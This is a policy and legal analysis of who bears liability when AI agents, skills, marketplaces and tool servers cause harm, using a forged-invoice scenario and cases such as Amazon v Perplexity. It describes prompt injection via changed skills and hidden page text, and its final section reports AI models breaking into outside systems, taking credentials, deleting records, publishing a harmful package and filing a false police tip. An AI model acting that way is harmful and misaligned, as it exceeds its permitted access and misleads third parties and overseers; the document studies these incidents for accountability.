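A host is also software, so the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies if its developer supplies it commercially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A malicious skill that a user installed later is probably not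 a vulnerability "contained in" the host, so discovering it may not by itself require a report.

The Cyber Resilience Act's rules on secure design apply from 11 December 2027. Nannini and colleagues note that most of the general technical standards are due only six weeks earlier. None of the planned standards for specific products covers AI agents, and the general ones don't address prompt injection. Host developers will have to work out themselves what "appropriate" security means for an agent that reads e-mails from strangers.

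China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services similarly make companies that offer these services to the public responsible for generated content and for personal information. The measures exclude organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an internal invoice agent.

### Component publishers

Article 25(4) of the AI Act is the rule most directly aimed at component suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies models, tools, services, components or processes for the system (European Commission, *Article 25*). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that without such help a provider may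 be unable to meet its own obligations.

Suppose a software company sells an agent that screens job applicants and uses the integration firm's server to fetch their applications. That agent is high-risk, so from December 2027 Article 25(4) will require the two companies to have an agreement. It doesn't require one for the finance team's agent, which is not high-risk.

The rule exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* still encourages open-source developers to document their work, and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the Act's open-source exemptions have limits. An author who sells a recruitment skill for use in a high-risk system needs an agreement, but one who publishes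 it under an open licence doesn't. The integration firm's position is less clear if it publishes its server's code but charges customers to use the copy it runs, because an open licence for the code doesn't make the paid service open.

The exemption protects volunteers, but the provider of a high-risk system is still fully responsible for a component whose author does not have to give the provider any information. The provider will have to inspect the component or choose another.

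A publisher could also become a provider under Article 25, which covers any "other third-party" that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A skill that turns an office agent into a recruitment tool might make such a change, but the text doesn't settle whether the skill's publisher or the company that installed it changed the purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

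The bookkeeper's skill contains only text, so it is not obvious that it counts as a product at all:

| EU law | Skill with text only | Skill with a script |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Not an AI system by itself; probably a component or process under Article 25(4) | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably outside, because the Act defines software as computer code | Covered if supplied commercially |
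| Revised Product Liability Directive | Unclear | Probably a product if supplied commercially |
| Digital Services Act | Covered as content that a marketplace stores | The same |

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A skill may be written like a manual, but an agent carries it out much as a computer carries out a program. Judging a skill by its function seems more sensible than judging it by its form, since an author could otherwise escape liability by replacing a script with a paragraph that has the same effect. Courts could limit this test to text that someone packages and supplies for agents to carry out, so that a web page doesn't become a product just because an agent follows it.

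### Marketplaces

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a marketplace that stores other people's skills is a hosting service. It isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. It must let people report illegal content and must give publishers reasons when it removes their listings. The Act imposes no general duty to search for illegal content.

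Stores where consumers buy from traders must also collect each trader's name, address, payment details and proof of identity, and make their best efforts to check them. If they learn that a trader sold something illegal, they must warn recent buyers. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in turnover are generally exempt from these duties.

These rules suit shops better than skill catalogues. If a hobbyist gives a skill away, there may be no trader or sale, and so no identity check. A password stealer is illegal, so a marketplace has to remove it after a credible report. But an invoice skill that can read the whole mailbox and contact outside servers may be legal. The Act would have required ClawHub to respond to reports about ClawHavoc, but not to scan uploads beforehand.

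American law gives marketplaces broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of someone else's content. That defence is weaker for a marketplace's own statements, such as a "passed audit" label on a skill.

Where the law doesn't settle who is liable, private terms often don't either. Jiang and colleagues found that skill platforms rarely specify who is responsible when a third-party skill causes harm.

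### Deployers

The finance team's company must not use AI in ways the AI Act prohibits, and it must take steps to help its staff understand AI. From December 2027, if its agent screened job applicants, the company would also have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it.

A deployer can become a provider by changing an agent's purpose. If the company started using the invoice agent to assess the creditworthiness of self-employed customers, it would take on the provider's duties under the December 2027 rules. The original provider would have to supply documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause to that effect in the host's terms could leave the company to comply without this help.

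The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to ordinary invoice work. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to use the personal data in its mailbox. The accounting service and the integration firm are normally processors, which handle data on the company's behalf. A model or host developer that receives the data only for this purpose is normally a processor too. The company needs a written contract with its processors, so the GDPR requires an agreement with the integration firm even though the AI Act doesn't. That agreement concerns the handling of personal data. The bookkeeper never receives any data, so has neither role.

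When the paper supplier's invoice went to a stranger, it may have included a contact person's name or a sole trader's bank details. The company must report such a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to harm people. Anyone who suffers damage can claim full compensation from either the controller or a processor that shares responsibility. British data protection law has a similar structure.

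In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve agents. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't decide which of several defendants should pay. A judge or jury may treat even voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

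### Outside services

The accounting service, as a processor, must secure the data it holds and tell the company promptly about a breach. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a service that runs only in the cloud, unless it forms part of a product from the same manufacturer. The Act would cover the integration firm's tool server if the firm sold it as a download. Neither data protection law nor the Act specifically requires the accounting service to record whether an agent or a person created a bill.

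One incident can trigger several reporting duties. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a healthcare agent that exposes patient records, which could require separate reports under cybersecurity and data protection law, with different forms and deadlines. A bank that used the agent might have to file another report under financial rules.

### Contracts, orders and careless mistakes

These statutes mostly determine what regulators can enforce. A company that wants its money back usually has to start with its contracts. Business software terms often cap the supplier's liability or exclude lost profits, and free components usually come with no warranty. The finance team may have no contract with the bookkeeper or the model's developer.

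The company also has to honour many commitments that its agent makes. The law generally treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense of a person or company that acts for another. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows software on both sides to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. If the finance agent orders 500 boxes of paper instead of 50, the company will probably owe for 500 unless the supplier knew or should have known about the mistake.

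In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to agree to trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal breached the exchange's contract. The court judged whether one side had known of the mistake by looking at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software. This test works for fixed programs but is harder to apply to a model that takes an action nobody specified.

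Courts have begun to deal with statements and decisions by AI systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Blycha and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a US court let a case proceed on the claim that a supplier of recruitment software had acted as an employer's agent. The ruling didn't find the supplier liable. Neither case involved a third-party skill.

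Someone without a contract can sue for negligence, but must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies can't avoid liability by calling an agent unpredictable, because published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable. This is a strong argument against a company that gave its agent unnecessary access. But English law and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as the loss from a false bill.

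Older payment disputes offer a closer comparison. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a fraudster posing as a car dealer by e-mail persuaded another dealer to send more than $700,000 to the wrong account. A US appeals court ordered a trial over which dealer had failed to take reasonable care. Under that approach, a court would ask whether the company had ignored unusual bank details and whether the supplier had failed to secure its mailbox.

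### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a significant way for people to seek compensation for harm from defective agents, because they don't have to prove fault. They must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says courts can presume a defect in some cases. It also says American law has not settled whether software is a product or a service. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, so it is unclear whether it covers downloaded software.

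The directive won't help the finance team's company. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. It would help someone at home whose agent deleted their family photographs because of a defective skill.

That person could sue the skill's commercial supplier if the skill counts as a product. The host's developer could also be liable if it supplied the skill or consented to its integration. Under the directive's recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect a component isn't consent. A developer that installs skills from its own store is therefore more exposed to liability than one whose host accepts any folder in the right format. Developers might avoid checking skills if checking looks like consent. Courts could prevent this by treating safety checks differently from a decision to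 supply a skill.

The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave the skill away wouldn't be liable under it. If a commercial host includes that skill in its own product, the host's developer can be liable for the defect.

### Who pays for a forged invoice?

Suppose the finance team's host automatically installs a new version of the bookkeeper's skill, with instructions to accept changed bank details from invoices. A forged invoice for 4,900 euros then arrives in the paper supplier's name, the agent posts it, and the company pays it.

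| Possible defendant | What the company must show | Where the proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever changed the skill | Who it was, and that they meant to deceive | The account may be false or stolen |
| Bookkeeper, if a thief used the account | A duty to protect users, and carelessness | There may be no contract, and the loss is purely financial |
| Marketplace | It knew of the change, or its assurance misled the company | It may have had no report, and a Pass label promises little |
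| Host developer | A careful developer would have required approval, and approval would have stopped the payment | The clerk might have approved the change anyway |
| Integration firm or accounting service | It should have refused the request | The token was valid and the request was within its scope |
| Model developer | The model was unreasonably unsafe | No known model resists every hidden instruction |

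The thief should pay, but the company may never find the thief and will probably bear the loss itself. It may still owe the real supplier for any genuine invoice, because paying an impostor doesn't usually settle a debt. Its insurance may not cover the loss. Nannini and colleagues cite research that found that traditional insurers are adding broad exclusions for AI and that specialist insurers cover only narrow risks.

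Better records would improve the company's case against the marketplace or the host's developer. The company could use a fingerprint of the skill to prove which version the agent followed, and the marketplace's records to show when the first complaint arrived. But the company would still have to prove that one party's mistake caused the payment. The host's developer could argue that the company should have limited the token, and the marketplace could argue that the host should have asked for approval.

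The position changes if an outsider suffers the loss. If the supplier is a sole trader whose bank details leaked, they can bring a data protection claim against the company without first identifying who changed the skill. The company could then try to recover the money from others, but it would face the problems in the table.

### Who should pay?

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no established legal doctrine for failures by autonomous agents. It describes proposals to make developers liable for defective design, or to make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. Supporters expect this to encourage safer products. The large differences between hosts running the same model support making host developers pay for unsafe designs. These differences are a weaker argument for making the model's developer pay for every loss, since a deployer may have chosen a weak host or granted access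 the agent didn't need.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places final responsibility on the end user for choosing to use the whole chain of services. It also makes the host, the software around the model, responsible for rejecting false results from tools. That is reasonable when the host can check the result, but no host could have detected from postmark-mcp's results that it was secretly copying emails. A duty to reject every false result would in practice make host developers liable even when they were not at fault.

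Legislators could instead make deployers strictly liable, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues warn that if companies have no practical way to limit or insure the risk, this could deter them from using agents. The argument has some force when the company is the only victim, but less when the agent harms a supplier who had no say in which skills the company installed. Strict liability towards outsiders would give that supplier one clear defendant and the company a reason to narrow its agent's permissions.

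Only marketplaces can see every upload, and they can spread the cost of fraud across many users. But even ClawHub's best scanner missed many of the skills that warranted human review. If marketplaces were liable for every miss, they might refuse skills from freelancers who can't afford insurance. It makes more sense to hold marketplaces liable when they ignore a credible report, fail to keep old versions or give a misleading assurance, because they can avoid those failures.

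*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Agent providers would be responsible for missing logs, ignored revocations and actions outside the granted scope. Outside services would be responsible for negligent security, and account holders for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. The paper acknowledges that its economic model doesn't produce a single correct liability rule. Its list omits skill authors and marketplaces, which matters in the forged invoice case because the changed skill could lead the agent to do something harmful within its granted scope, without any fraudulent instruction from the account holder.

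Any of these rules would depend on evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect when a defendant withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. Extending a similar presumption to business losses would help the finance team if the host's developer refused to hand over its logs. The law would also have to specify which records each party must keep and for how long, because the presumption would not help if nobody had kept any.

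## Who decides which agents may use a website or make a payment?

The operator of an outside service can refuse an agent before it causes a loss, whereas courts decide who bears the loss afterwards. The accounting company in effect regulates the agents that depend on it by setting permissions, call limits and prices, though no public body has approved its rules.

The accounting company offers an interface for software, but most web shops offer only pages for people to read and click. If the clerk asks the finance agent to buy 50 boxes of paper from the supplier's web shop, the agent opens the pages in a browser, fills a basket and pays with the company's card. The shop can block the agent at any of these steps, and the card network or the bank can refuse the payment.

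### Ways to refuse an agent

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Customers agree not to use agents, or to use only those that identify themselves | The terms bind the customer, not the agent's maker |
| robots.txt | A public file names programs and the pages they may fetch | Programs can ignore it, and it works only for those with a known name |
| Blocking | The shop looks for signs of automation and refuses the page | It can mistake people for agents, and agents can imitate people |
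| Limits and fees | The shop caps or charges for each program's requests | It has to recognise the program each time |

Amazon uses several of these. On 22 September 2026 its robots.txt file barred 99 named programs, including one of Google's shopping agents, from the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). The file couldn't bar Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched two weeks earlier, because Meta publishes no name for it that the file could list.

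### One signed request

A browser sends each website a short label, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Any program can send any label, so it proves nothing. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that outsiders can't forge. Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, helped to draft it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on it in 2025. If the finance agent's host supports it, a request to the paper shop works like this:

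1. The host's developer creates a pair of linked keys in advance. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent asks for a page, the host signs the shop's domain name, the location of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires. It can add a random number so that the shop can reject a copied signature.
3. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature, the domain name and the times.
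4. The shop applies its own rule for that developer's agents. For example, it might let them read prices but not check out.

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key recently signed a request to this shop. It doesn't identify the clerk or show that anyone wanted paper. It also doesn't have to cover the order's contents, so the shop can't rely on it later to prove that the agent asked for 50 boxes.

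A missing signature proves even less, because the visitor may be a person using an ordinary browser, which doesn't sign its requests, or an agent meant to look like a person. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a shop admit agents it trusts, but the shop must still detect automated behaviour to catch the others.

Signing is harder for agents that run on the user's computer. If every copy of the program contained the same private key, someone could extract it and impersonate the developer. The developer can instead sign on its own servers or give each copy a different key.

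### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading court case concerns an agent that didn't identify itself. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and respect Amazon's decisions about agents.

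Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The CFAA forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that Perplexity broke this rule by using its servers to direct the assistant inside customers' password-protected accounts. Perplexity replied that none of its computers had ever contacted Amazon's, and that the assistant did only what users told it to do.

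On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because the users' permission could not replace Amazon's (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

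The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the assistant carries them out in the browser. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

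The court ruled only on what "access" meant on the facts before it. It did not decide claims outside the hacking laws, or whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. On 10 September the court refused to rehear the case.

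On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The amended complaint relies more on contract law. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December a judge had dismissed parts of it but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law.

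The August ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on users' own machines. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents visit. But where the software runs makes little difference to most of a shop's concerns. An agent on a laptop can buy the wrong item or follow a hidden instruction just as easily as one in a data centre.

### Muse and the customer's contract

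Muse runs in the cloud, so the August ruling may not protect Meta. Each user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, where the agent operates a browser. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Muse can send e-mails, book flights and connect to services such as Gmail and Ticketmaster. People still rarely buy through agents and more often use them to compare products before buying on their own.

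Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI agent, and Meta refused. On 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent violated its conditions of use. Those conditions require agents to identify themselves in each web request, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon also said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

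Meta had said on the day Muse launched that a separate program in the user's virtual machine holds the real passwords, while the agent works with stand-ins. Another component swaps in the real password as a request leaves the machine. This resembles the credential-holding gateway that would keep the finance agent from leaking its keys. But Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design and no published evidence for Amazon's claim.

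Amazon could enforce its conditions without going to court because Muse's users had accepted them when they opened their accounts. Any shop that can recognise the agent can do the same, though Amazon hasn't explained how it recognised Muse. This approach also involves customers in a dispute between two companies. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could sue the users and warns that people may face legal risks if they don't check the terms of every site they visit.

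### Paying with a signed mandate

Even if the paper shop admits the finance agent, it needs to know that the payment is good. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and banks evidence of what a buyer had approved. The evidence consists of mandates, which are digital documents that a buyer or shop signs. In AP2's first version, the clerk could buy the paper without being present at checkout:

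1. The clerk asks for up to 50 boxes of paper, for no more than 1,200 euros, by Friday. The host turns this into an intent mandate, which the clerk reads and signs with a key on their phone.
2. The agent finds the paper and sends the shop the mandate. The shop prepares a basket of 50 boxes for 1,100 euros and signs it, which commits the shop to those items and that price.
3. The agent checks the basket against the intent mandate. If the shop isn't sure what the clerk wants, it can ask the clerk to confirm.
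4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.
5. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the cardholder to confirm.

If the clerk is present at checkout, they sign the basket itself, which is then called a cart mandate. This gives the shop stronger evidence, because the clerk has approved the exact items and price.

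Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, which start from different parts of the purchase:

| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard's Agent Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | April 2025 |
| Central method | A signed web request, built on Web Bot Auth, shows the shop that Visa has approved the agent and whether it is browsing or paying | An "agentic token" replaces the card number and ties the payment to a particular agent |
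| Who makes the main check | The shop, before it admits the agent | The network and the bank, when the payment arrives |
| Problem it mainly addresses | Shops blocking genuine buyers' agents as bots | Agents holding card numbers that a thief could use elsewhere |

The two schemes overlap in practice, since Visa also offers tokens for agents and Mastercard also uses Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise agents. Neither scheme requires AP2, although Mastercard worked with Google on the Verifiable Intent standard. Visa's protocol is also meant to work with x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*.

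A card network can check that a token is valid, that it belongs to a registered agent and that the amount is within any limit set on the token. It can also compare the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending. But it normally sees only that 1,100 euros went to a paper shop, not what was bought. Even if it could see the items, it couldn't tell whether hidden text on a product page had steered the agent to an expensive brand, or whether the clerk had read the mandate before signing it.

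### When the buyer disputes the purchase

The company would start a dispute over the paper in the same way as any other card dispute. It complains to the bank that issued the card, which can reverse the payment through the network. The shop's bank can contest this with evidence, and if the banks can't agree, the network decides. Mandates change the evidence available to them:

| Complaint | What the mandates show | What remains uncertain |
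|---|---|---|
| The clerk never ordered any paper | Whether someone signed with the clerk's key | A thief may have used the clerk's unlocked phone |
| The agent ordered 500 boxes after the clerk had allowed 50 | The order broke the limit in the intent mandate | Whether the agent, the host or the shop should have stopped it |
| The clerk approved a basket of 500 boxes by mistake | The clerk's signature supports the shop | Whether the screen displayed the quantity clearly |
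| The paper never arrived | The shop promised to supply it | Whether it did, which depends on delivery records |

Signed mandates therefore protect shops as well as buyers. A customer who approves baskets without reading them will find it harder to get money back than one whose agent exceeded a clear limit. The mandate's wording also matters. If the clerk had signed for "office paper, up to 12,000 euros", 500 boxes might have been within the mandate. The law and the card network's rules still decide who bears the loss, and they were written mostly with human buyers in mind.

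Buyers have less protection with x402 because it has no built-in equivalent of a card reversal. It typically moves stablecoins, which are digital tokens that follow the value of an ordinary currency. x402 may suit an agent paying a few cents for a web page, but it is a poor fit for a large order that might not arrive.

### May a platform refuse its rivals' agents?

A shop that blocks agents may be protecting its customers, its revenue or both. Amazon has its own shopping assistant in its search bar and an agent, Buy for Me, that purchases from other retailers. It also earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to a GeekWire figure cited by Search Engine Journal, and that business depends on people looking at its pages. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon wants to keep Comet out because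 agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements.

Amazon replies that Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, the same things Amazon asks of Meta. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, but the same rule can weaken a new rival far more than Amazon. Amazon loses little when a brand leaves Buy for Me, while an agent that can't use Amazon is much less useful to many shoppers.

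Security is the strongest reason to let services decide. The browser company Brave found a flaw in Comet that let hidden instructions reach data in a user's other open tabs, and Amazon cited Comet's weaknesses in its complaint, according to Search Engine Journal. A shop that can't recognise agents will also find it harder to stop one faulty agent product from placing thousands of bad orders. Agents also add costs. Chaffer reports Amazon's complaint that Comet generated views of adverts that no person saw, which Amazon had to filter out at considerable expense.

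These reasons support a rule that agents must identify themselves. They are weaker grounds for refusing every outside agent, including those that comply with such a rule. Amazon's own agents could have similar flaws, so the reasons apply to them too, although Amazon can inspect and correct its own agents directly.

Supporters of user choice argue that people should be free to pick the software they use to visit a website. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were among those backing Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote for the appeals court that barring Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon told the court that the ruling had reduced website owners' ability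 to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents.

American competition law generally lets companies choose whom they deal with, and makes only narrow exceptions even for monopolies. The European Union is stricter with dominant companies. Its Digital Markets Act bars Amazon from favouring its own products in search rankings, but has no explicit rule that an online shop must let its customers' agents use its site.

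In the closest European case, Meta is the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating a Meta policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's business interface while Meta's own assistant remained in the app. Meta said that chatbots strained systems it hadn't designed for them. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that the policy broke competition law. Meta now faces complaints about Muse that are similar to its own objection to rival assistants on WhatsApp.

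Chaffer suggests that the user should decide for whom an agent acts, and the platform should decide where it may act. This separates two kinds of permission that the parties often confuse, but it doesn't limit the platform's power to refuse. Chaffer recognises that an agent with perfect credentials is useless if the services it needs won't admit it, and calls for fair access to those services.

European payment law offers a more specific model. Banks must let a licensed company start payments from a customer's account if the customer agrees. The company must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank may refuse it only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, not because it is a competitor, and must report those reasons to the regulator.

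Copying all of this for shopping agents would be expensive. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home is unlikely to obtain a licence, and a small shop has no staff to assess each new agent. Legislators could apply a lighter duty to only the largest platforms. Those platforms would have to give a security reason for refusing an agent that identifies itself, and hold their own agents to the same standard. The paper supplier could still refuse any agent, and the clerk could easily buy paper elsewhere.

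## How are incidents reported and faulty components withdrawn?

A shop can refuse a faulty agent and a company can uninstall a harmful skill, but both have to learn of the problem first. When the paper supplier phoned on Wednesday, the finance team traced the leaked invoice to a line added to the invoice skill on Saturday. Other companies may have installed the same version. Protecting them takes several steps by different parties:

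| Step | Who can take it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Report the skill, with its fingerprint and the mail record | The finance team | The listing and every installed copy |
| Confirm the fault by comparing Saturday's version with the previous one | Marketplace | The listing and every installed copy |
| Delist the skill | Marketplace | Every installed copy |
| Warn users | Marketplace, if it knows who they are | Copies whose users miss the warning |
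| Disable installed copies | Host developers; each company | Passwords and tokens that the skill has already leaked |
| Revoke tokens and change passwords | Each company, at each service | Data that has already left |
| Check for damage | Each company, with its service providers | Anything the logs didn't record |

Delisting only stops new installations. The host loads the skill from the company's own machine, so the skill will keep sending invoices to the "archive" address after the listing disappears. Copies of postmark-mcp likewise kept working after its developer deleted it from npm.

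Even a quick removal can come too late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of its models published a harmful package on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, during a security test. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems. Removing the package could not cancel those credentials, because only the security company could do that.

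A team in a hurry can also destroy evidence. In May 2026, a contractor's personal GitHub account exposed keys to cloud systems belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA took the files out of public view but kept a copy for investigators. It also took its development systems offline and reset the credentials. The finance team should similarly save Saturday's version of the skill before uninstalling it, in case the marketplace deletes the only other copy.

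### How software catalogues withdraw a release

Package catalogues handle mistakes and attacks differently. A developer who publishes a broken release on PyPI can "yank" it, which makes installation tools skip it unless a project requires that exact version. This avoids breaking software that depends on the release, but a yanked password stealer could still be installed, so PyPI's administrators remove malicious packages altogether. npm's administrators often replace a malicious package with a harmless placeholder so that nobody else can register its name.

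The timing of a warning also depends on whether the fault is accidental or malicious. Researchers who find an accidental flaw usually tell the developer privately and allow time for a fix, often up to 90 days, before publishing. If a component is malicious, its developer may be the attacker, and waiting gives the attack longer to work. The developer could also be innocent, since a thief may have taken over the account. The marketplace should therefore delist the component first, then contact the developer through a channel other than that account.

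Public databases such as CVE and OSV help companies find faulty components they have already installed. OSV lists packages by name and version in a format that programs can read, so a company can check its software against the entries every night. This works less well for skills, because their format doesn't require a version number and two publishers can use the same name. A fingerprint identifies a skill's exact text, but an attacker can change the fingerprint by changing one word.

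Some software makers can also disable installed copies. Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a block list of malicious extensions and automatically uninstalls any extension on it. Host developers could do the same for skills, though a mistaken block could stop a company from sending invoices for a day. Letting the company's administrator see the reason for a block and override it would reduce that risk.

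To withdraw a remote tool server, a company has to block the connection and revoke the server's tokens, because it has nothing to uninstall. The server's operator can fix the fault for every customer at once, but if the operator keeps no copy of the old code, nobody can later determine what the server did.

### Agents that acted on other people's systems

People can search for a harmful component by its name or fingerprint. When an AI company's own agent does something harmful on an outside system, the people affected may have no such identifier, and the company may be the only one that can tell them. Several AI companies had to notify affected people in 2026.

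OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over five days the agent broke into several other outside computers to reach Hugging Face. In September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). A spokesman said the company had taken "a series of actions" after the Hugging Face incident (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

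The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the case with the most serious impact, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in September that this model had also deleted records. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

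The search had also missed a case. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This turned up no other case as severe, but a later review found less serious ones, including the false tip to Philadelphia police:

| Anthropic's cases | When they happened | When Anthropic found them | When it told those affected |
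|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one on 30 July |
| A fourth case | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as someone who might have seen a person matching a description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The tip never reached investigators, and police later found it in the site's records, labelled as spam.

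The police called the 81-day delay in telling them about an AI model's fake murder tip "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, so a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days. Better monitoring could have shortened it far more.

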